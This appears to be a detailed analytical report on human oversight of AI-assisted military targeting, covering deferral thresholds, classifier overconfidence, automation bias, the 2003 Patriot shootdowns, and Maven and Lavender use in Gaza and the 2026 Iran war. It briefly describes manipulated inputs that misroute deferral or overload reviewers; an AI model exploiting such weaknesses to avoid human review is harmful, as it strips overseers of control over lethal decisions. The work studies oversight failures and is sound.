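A simple rule underlies many of these methods. Suppose a drone's software estimates that striking a particular truck would be an error with probability p, and that such an error causes a loss L. If the drone strikes without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the call costs c, and the operator catches a fraction h of errors. The expected loss is then c + p × (1 − h) × L. Asking is the cheaper choice when

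c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × h × L > c

The drone should therefore ask whenever p is greater than c / (h × L). The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| Cost of a call (c) | Loss from an error (L) | Share of errors caught (h) | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.0002% |

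The first two rows show that, under this rule, the machine asks a less reliable reviewer less often. This is reasonable for a business, which should pay less for worse advice. For a weapon it is a problem, because weak human oversight leads to even less oversight. If a commander gives an operator more drones (a higher fan-out), each call takes attention from more machines, so c rises, and the operator has less time to think, so h probably falls. In the table, doubling c and halving h together raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The commander could hire more operators or train them better, but the rule treats h as fixed and so doesn't account for these options.

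The threshold also means that some errors will go unreviewed. If the drone asks an operator only when the chance of a mistake is above 0.2 percent, an army that carries out 10,000 strikes just below that level should expect about 20 mistaken strikes that no operator had a chance to stop.

The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting a correct target. If the reviewer wrongly spares 1 percent of genuine army trucks, and each mistake does the army 50 units of harm, asking does about half a unit more harm on average. With a perfect catch rate, this raises the threshold for asking from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent. A commander would want to include this harm, but each such addition makes the drone ask less often.

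A fixed budget of operator time leads to the same rule. If the drones find 240 trucks in an hour and the operator can look at 60, the software should send the 60 with the highest p × h × L. The lowest value among those 60 acts as the threshold for asking the operator. Nobody has to choose this threshold, because it depends on how many operators are on duty and rises when there are fewer of them.

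### What the rule leaves to policy

The rule does not determine L, the loss from killing a civilian by mistake. If c is one minute of an operator's time, an L of 1,000 equates that loss with less than 17 hours of one operator's work. No government would defend that figure in public, but a weapon's settings can imply it even if nobody writes it down. Reviewers could calculate L from those settings. If a drone stops asking when the chance of a mistaken strike falls below 0.2 percent, each call takes a minute and operators catch half of the errors, its designers have in effect set L at 1,000 minutes of operator time.

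A much higher L removes most of the saving. If L is a million, the drone should ask whenever the chance of an error is above two in a million. No classifier could be that sure about a truck on a farm road, so the drone would ask about practically every truck. How much labour the method saves therefore depends heavily on how little weight its designers give to a mistake. Commanders can answer that delay also does harm, sometimes by costing their own soldiers' lives, and c can include that harm. But then someone has to decide how many minutes or soldiers to weigh against a civilian, and an engineer tuning a threshold has no authority to do so.

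The rule also assumes that a person's judgment is worth only the errors it corrects. The Red Cross holds that people must make the legal assessments themselves, which suggests that their judgment has a value of its own. One can add this to the rule as v:

ask when p × h × L + v > c

If v is greater than c, the drone must always ask, however accurate it becomes, whereas a sufficiently accurate drone need never ask if v is zero. Much of the disagreement between those who want a person to approve each strike and those who want the fewest errors is about the size of v. The case for a small v is strongest when the operator approves by reflex. Judgments of proportionality provide the strongest case for a large v, because there is no agreed right answer against which to measure the software's error. Two careful officers may disagree about whether destroying a truck justifies the risk to a nearby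 house, so it is unclear what p would mean.

Someone must also decide who checks the cases that the machine never refers to a human. The US directive has no general rule that a weapon must consult its operator when it is uncertain about a target. A military service could therefore field a drone that asks for help exactly as designed, while nobody is responsible for reviewing the strikes it makes without asking.

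### Errors that never reach a person

All these methods rely on the machine's own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong when the machine is wrong about the target. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, observe that when a system automatically accepts confident predictions, its confident errors "propagate silently". Robots have the same problem with actions. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that a robot that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements "can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp". Training such a robot to imitate people doesn't teach it to tell whether its own attempt is working.

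The evidence closest to a drone's view comes from satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition models on clear pictures and then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the models stayed so confident that hardly any of their answers would have gone to a person. Discarding the least confident tenth of answers, which should have removed many errors, did not improve accuracy in severe conditions and made the most overconfident models slightly less accurate. Models trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs.

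The clouds were artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so a weapon's software might do better. But the experiment shows how a machine that asks a human for help at the right times in clear weather could stop asking under cloud, when its accuracy collapses.

Software can also be overconfident about kinds of object that were missing from its training data. *VX-One* (2026) describes software that sorts network traffic into harmless activity and types of attack. When its developers left one type of attack out of the training data, the software mostly labelled that attack harmless. In five of seven such tests, its median confidence on the unfamiliar cases was at least 99.9 percent. At that confidence, the estimated p is at most 0.1 percent, so under the illustrative rule the software would not call even a perfect reviewer. The developers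 also found that no single threshold worked across settings.

Armies should expect both problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, lists new target types, unfamiliar conditions, deliberate manipulation and jamming among the things such software must handle.

An enemy has every reason to try to fool a drone. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) showed that manipulated inputs can send cases to the wrong decision-maker or overload reviewers, and it offers a training method that makes deferral more resistant. An army that tested its deferral software only on data that no one had manipulated would learn little about how the software behaves in a war.

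### How engineers can reduce the danger

One remedy is better calibration, which means making a system's confidence match its accuracy, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 percent confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran what they describe as the first study of calibration in robots that act on instructions and camera images, and proposed two lightweight corrections. *CalVLA* goes further by training the robot on whether its attempts succeeded, so that its confidence better separates failures from successes. Its developers caution that this does not show that calling for help when confidence is low would do any good.

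A model calibrated on ordinary data may become miscalibrated when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues tried a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence using clear images. For the satellite and aerial models under moderate cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points both before and after the correction. A more elaborate method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

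A more promising approach, from Shin and Kim, replaces the classifier's own confidence with a second detector, which checks whether an image's internal features are typical of the label the classifier has given it. In 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, the detector warned of errors at least as well as the classifier's confidence did, and it helped most where that confidence had worked worst. On a battlefield, it could still miss errors where the image's features look typical of the wrong label.

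Random audits would catch some of the errors that every alarm misses. Along with the doubtful trucks, the software would send the operator a random sample of those it was sure about, so a confident error would be as likely to be checked as any other confident call. But it takes many audits to show that errors are rare. By a common rule of thumb, if n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the software is wrong in fewer than 0.2 percent of the cases it is sure about, an army would need about 1,500 checks with no errors, or about 3,000 if its auditors catch only half of the errors they see. At one audit per hundred strikes, 1,500 checks would take 150,000 strikes. An army would do better to run most of its audits in exercises and on recorded footage, where it knows what each vehicle was, and to repeat them whenever the software, the season or the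 enemy's vehicles change. Audits before live strikes would still be worthwhile because they can also stop an error before the strike happens.

Engineers can also set the threshold so that the drone asks more often than it would under the rule. This helps when the software is moderately unsure, but it does little about errors that the software makes with 99.9 percent confidence. It also takes more of the operator's time, and an operator with twice as many calls may judge each one less well. Designers could avoid part of this problem by measuring how h changes with the number of calls before they choose a threshold.

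A conservative design needs a safe response for when nobody answers. *LazyDAgger* assumed that a robot could pause while it waited for a person. A drone can pause by holding fire, at the risk of losing its target. The basic rule only compares asking with striking, so it leaves out this option. If jamming cuts the link, the drone cannot ask, and if it followed the rule literally, it would strike the truck even if the truck was a doubtful target. Its designers have to add an instruction to hold fire in that case.

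## How well do people check what machines hand them?

Asking an operator to check a doubtful truck prevents a mistaken strike only if the operator notices the machine's mistake. In experiments and in combat, people who check automated advice miss many of its errors. They tend to miss more when errors are rare, time is short or they have been trained to trust the machine. An army that relies on human checks therefore needs to know what share of errors its operators catch. This share is the h in the rule for when a machine should ask for help. Published figures for soldiers approving real targets are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and accident investigations.

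### Why checking fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase, rather than eliminate, problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators must then handle the hardest cases with little practice. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments and found that both experts and beginners neglected to check automation, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not prevent this.

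Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a strike on a farmer's truck because the software labelled it an army truck, or to miss a bus that the software did not mark. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment on emergency evacuations in which people followed a robot's directions to the exit even when the route was roundabout.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. If an operator sees one truck a minute and the software mislabels one in 20, an error comes up about every 20 minutes. If it mislabels one in 1,000, the operator may check carefully for two full shifts without finding an error.

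Operators who mostly watch a machine also lose track of the wider situation, which researchers call being "out of the loop". They then have little information to check the machine's label against.

Finally, skills fade when people stop using them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on officers who ran Patriot air-defence batteries. For 12 years the Army had trained them mainly to counter ballistic missiles, and the briefing said some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied".

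### Experiments on human checking

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the experiment closest to a military identification task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person decided in ten more rounds whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had ten seconds for the easier pictures and seven for the harder ones. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

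People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested and trained raised it by less than two. People changed their answers most often when a human analyst with extensive training advised them, so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to any expert.

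The 23 percent includes people who sensibly changed a wrong answer on good advice, so it is not an error rate. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly while practicing and had little AI background, about half of the relevant changes corrected a mistake. Following the machine was therefore about as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one. Among those who had also done badly but had a lot of AI background, nearly 70 percent of the relevant changes corrected a mistake.

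People can also trust machines too little. In a newer online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so undervaluing a machine's advice does not guarantee careful checking.

The direction of these effects probably carries over to soldiers, but the percentages should not be used to estimate how safe a weapon is. Horowitz and Kahn argue that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to differ much from the public. That is plausible for a glance at a silhouette, but the participants in their study worked for minutes, with nothing at stake, and about half of the advice they received was wrong. A soldier may work for hours with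 software that is nearly always right, which should make the rare error harder to catch. Military training could also move the results in either direction, since an army can teach its crews to question a machine or to obey it. A better test would use serving operators and vary their working conditions. *Bias in the loop* varied conditions in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, changing the quality of the AI's first three suggestions and the burden of the task.

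### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, injuring nobody. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had studied the system since the late 1970s, led the Army's review of how its crews performed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were friendly fire.

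Patriot's operators had to approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but could only veto shots in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army became convinced that it worked.

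The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer had sent the Tornado an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and received no reply. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A Tornado descending to land also matched the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

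The crew had few ways to discover the mistake. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF check that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, possibly because the two times are measured from different moments.

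The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

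After the Tornado's loss, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but made them keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and switched a launcher to ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement on April 2, as two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to the official findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile.

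Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that is what happened, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because having two radars close together helped create the false track.

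According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only meant to prepare for a launch and told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, that order was enough to make them fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

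An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command's investigators had also found breaches of standard launch procedures, which the published summary did not describe.

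Much of the cause lay in decisions made years earlier. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the Army did not teach operators about it. After 1991 the Army also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. The Army's investigators criticised the training for drilling crews in routines instead of teaching them judgment.

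The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks. The war in Iraq was different, with batteries engaging nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms beside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would then have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software had classified 99.99 percent of sorties correctly.

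*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the danger much, given how little time and information they had. That seems right in the Tornado case, where the crew had no good way to check the machine's output. It seems less convincing in the F/A-18 case, because an officer who thoroughly understood the automatic mode would have known the effect of ordering launchers to ready.

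The Army later taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and added more oversight before a launch. But in a later test of upgraded software, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent", and the training for that test had been inadequate. Patriot had long been required to have "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term. Some decision-makers took it to mean little more than having a person at the controls.

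People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. An engineer had pushed unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, the crew had to calculate the change from separate readings during a fight. Aegis may also have given the airliner's track number to a different aircraft without alerting anyone, so that a crew member who asked about the airliner got an answer about a Navy plane that was landing.

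Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials considered the incident preventable, despite weeks of intense operations under missile and drone threats. The investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

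### How doubling the output can triple the errors

The effect of a falling catch rate is easy to underestimate. If software makes N recommendations, a share p of them are wrong and an operator catches a share h of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get through is

errors = N × p × (1 − h)

An operator who checks 1,000 recommendations, 5 percent of them wrong, and catches 60 percent of the errors will let 20 through. A commander then doubles the pace, and the catch rate falls to 40 percent because the operator has half as long for each one. These figures are illustrative:

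| | Original pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 60 |

Output doubles, and the number of missed errors triples, from 20 to 60. Volume alone would have raised it to 40, and hurried checking adds the other 20. A report that counted only the errors caught would show an improvement, from 30 to 40.

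To keep the number of missed errors at 20, the operator would have to catch 80 percent at twice the pace, which is unlikely. Alternatively, engineers could improve the software until only about 1.7 percent of its recommendations were wrong, but better software may make the operator less attentive. If the error rate at the original pace fell from 5 to 1 percent and the catch rate fell to 30 percent because errors had become so rare, seven errors would get through instead of 20. An army should want that improvement. But the operator would now be catching three errors in 1,000 recommendations, so nearly all of the safety would come from the software, and the operator would be out of practice if the software's accuracy suddenly dropped.

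### Remedies and their costs

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn that the usual remedies for human error, including training, procedures and more automation, can make a problem worse. These remedies also take time. An operator who spends a minute on each of the 1,000 recommendations needs almost 17 hours, even without added safeguards.

Training takes operators away from their posts but need not slow down each decision. Horowitz and Kahn's results offer some support for training, since people with more background in AI were better at telling good advice from bad, though the researchers did not provide that background. The Patriot tests after 2003 are evidence against it, as is Parasuraman and Manzey's review, which found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. The most promising kind of training teaches crews how their particular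 system fails. An hour spent on what "ready" does in automatic mode might have saved the F/A-18. Hawley adds that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which people most need to step in, and that the Army moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient.

Explanations could show an operator why the software reached its answer. MIT Technology Review describes a Patriot screen that displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, which gave the crew little to examine. The *Vincennes* case shows the value of displaying the right evidence, which there was whether the plane was climbing. But an accurate explanation can still mislead. The Patriot screen could have accurately shown the crew that shot down the Tornado that the object was descending towards them and had not answered the IFF challenge, which would have reinforced their mistake. A more useful display would have added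 that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look the same. Reading explanations for 15 seconds each would add more than four hours to the 1,000 checks.

A display of the software's uncertainty takes only a moment to read. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement in their experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. They also found that people try less hard when the AI is confident, which is a reason for caution if people must check every case. This is especially worrying for weapons, because target-recognition software can be most confident when cloud or an unfamiliar vehicle has caused it to make a mistake.

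A minimum review time would stop operators from approving targets at a glance. The British finding on the Tornado is the best argument for it, since a short delay would probably have allowed the mistaken label to be corrected. Commanders can object that the same delay would be fatal against a real missile, which is a reason to set different minimums for different threats. A minimum time also can't ensure that operators use it to think. The standby arrangement after the Tornado's loss was meant to create a pause for judgment, but it failed because the officer misunderstood what would end the pause. If operators who now take 30 seconds had to take a minute, an army would need twice as many of them to review the same number of targets in the same time.

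A cap on workload addresses the cause of the falling catch rate more directly. If two operators shared the 2,000 recommendations and each kept the 60 percent rate, 40 errors would get through instead of 60, but this would take a second operator's time. Without a second operator, half of the recommendations would have to wait, and some targets would be gone by the time they were reviewed. The cap should not be so low that operators grow bored. Hussein and Abbass describe systems that adjust the amount of automation to the workload. These can relieve an operator at busy moments, but choosing the level gives the operator another task, and letting the software choose gives it more authority just when people are least able to supervise it.

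A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses, but checking everything twice doubles the labour. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors independently, together they catch 84 percent, and only 8 of the 50 errors in the original example get through. The benefit shrinks quickly if the second person sees that the first has approved the target. If that person then catches only a tenth of the 20 errors the first one missed, 18 get through. Reviewers influenced one another in the F/A-18 case, where two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake and encouraged one another. The second reviewer should therefore judge before seeing the first one's answer and, where possible, use different information, such as the wider airspace picture that the Tornado's attackers lacked.

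Planted errors let an army test its operators during ordinary work. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In a targeting system, the software would occasionally label a known civilian vehicle as military and record whether the operator objected. Operators would see errors more often, which should help them stay attentive, and would get prompt feedback. Checking 20 planted errors in 1,000 recommendations would take about 20 minutes. The system must make it impossible for an approved test target to lead to a real attack, and operators must not start dismissing real problems as tests. They may also learn to spot the tests. American government auditors found in the 1980s that crews in Aegis trials could work out the direction, timing and type of simulated threats from how the trials ran.

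None of these remedies has strong supporting evidence from combat. Caps on workload and independent second reviews have the clearest logic, but both need more people, and much of the reason for automating the work was to use fewer people.

### What officials could measure

Officials deciding whether to field a weapon could ask how often its operators catch planted errors. Estimating that rate takes many tests. If an operator catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent, which is enough to distinguish an operator who catches 60 percent from one who catches 40. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes in practice, including those it reports with high confidence.

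Time per decision is easy to record, but an average can hide very short decisions. An operator who averages 30 seconds may spend 55 seconds on half of the targets and five on the rest. Officials should look at the shortest decisions and check whether operators hurry when the software displays high confidence. A long decision does not prove careful thought, so these times are mainly useful for finding reviews that were too short for the operator to have really checked the target.

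Testers should take all these measurements at peak load, with ordinary crews and events the crews do not expect. Hawley reports that Patriot's problems reappeared when tests departed from the script. He also criticises the Army's reliance on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system often do not know what they are missing. In an exercise, testers can pause the screen and question operators, as researchers did with the drone pilots. In a real operation, the interruption would be dangerous, and perhaps nobody would know the right answers.

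Armies could also record overrides, the cases in which an operator rejects the software's advice. A low override rate might mean that the software is excellent or that the operator approves everything. Even an identical rate can conceal very different work. Each of these three operators rejects 20 of 1,000 recommendations:

| Operator | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Errors that get through |
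|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator with good software | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator who misses most errors | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Operator who rejects at random | 50 | 1 | 19 | 49 |

All three have an override rate of 2 percent. Officials have to count rejections of good and bad advice separately to tell them apart, which requires planting errors or investigating what the targets really were.

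## What has happened in wars where targeting needed fewer people?

In recent wars, software has taken over much of the work of finding and listing targets, but people have usually still made the final decision to strike. The work now goes much faster. In exercises, about 20 American soldiers have done work that once took a staff of more than 2,000. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. How well people checked those targets is mostly unknown, because the armed forces involved have published very little about it.

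### Maven and the cell of twenty

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more footage than its analysts could watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting program from the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. When the user selects one, the software uses distance, fuel and time to rank the weapons that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

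Maven has mainly taken over the searching and the paperwork. People still validate its labels, choose the targets and send each request up the chain of command for approval.

The best-known staffing figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven and watched the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps develop it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled fleeting targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

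A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable even if the comparison is rough. But it comes from exercises, in which units fire at practice targets with no civilians nearby. Probasco left out details of how forces use the system because it is still in service, so the comparison covers efficiency but not how often targets are mistaken. It also counts only the people in the cell, leaving out those who maintain the system and those at the 21 or more software companies that helped develop it.

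Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Counting dismissals is sensible because a goal that counted only strikes would reward people for approving them.

People need to check the software's labels. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, so these figures are probably out of date, but they still show why the number of people in the cell is a poor measure of success on its own. In one encouraging example from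 Probasco, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. Software may not flag such a problem itself. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence.

Maven's use in combat became public in 2024, after American strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The US military had never before said this about particular strikes. Local people reported up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty.

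### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Unlike Maven's image-recognition models, which look for objects, Israel's Lavender reportedly marked people. In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the army had used it in Gaza to list suspected militants for killing. The list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home at night, when they were with their families.

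Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. To explain the motive, the report, which Progressive Hub reposted, cites an earlier text that described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Officers still authorised each bombing, but early in the war they had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. In the excerpt published by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

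That check could catch only one kind of mistake. If Lavender had marked a woman, the officer would notice. If it had marked a male teacher or a man with a militant's name, the officer would approve him, and another minute spent on the same check would not have helped. The time saved was enormous, though. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the list would take one person more than 18 years. (The officers' account does not establish that anyone approved the whole list.)

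The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024) and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In the same response, which the IDF published, it said that Israel strikes only military targets and respects proportionality and precaution.

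*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts are partly compatible, because a database can still put names in front of an officer, and tired officers can skip independent checks that the army requires. They conflict over whether the officers did the checks, and a log of how long each approval took could largely settle that. The officers had first-hand knowledge and little obvious reason to make themselves look careless, but they were anonymous and could describe only the work they saw.

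Other assessments have been critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to gains in speed more than in accuracy. It added that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the military's systems.

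### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven existed. By March 11 the total had passed 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the Centcom commander, said that AI could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

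A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, did not limit each review to 86 seconds, because many people work at once and much of the work on fixed sites is done earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former officials, that the United States has compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which some ten people could cover in two eight-hour shifts each. The opening pace alone therefore did not force reviewers to rush their checks on targets planned in advance. Targets that appeared during the campaign would have been harder to check, and Central Command has not published how many reviewers it had for either kind.

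Accounts of what AI did on that first day vary a good deal:

- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets.
- Air Force Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.
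- The New York Times, in an article reprinted as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps point out places of interest to intelligence officers.

Defense One (2026) also cautions that Claude is only one part of Maven. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not the fixed sites already on its lists. The claim that AI chose 1,000 targets therefore goes beyond the evidence. Software probably helped staff prioritise targets and plan strikes, and an unknown share of those targets came from lists that people had drawn up before the war.

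The report of drafted legal justifications deserves more attention. Someone still has to judge whether a strike is proportionate, even if a draft saves a military lawyer an hour of typing. A lawyer who starts from a finished argument for the strike may look less hard for reasons against it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said at least 175 people were killed, most of them children. AP (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

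The Pentagon has released no official findings. In March, officials and others familiar with the investigation told the New York Times that, according to preliminary findings, the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the missile's coordinates. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

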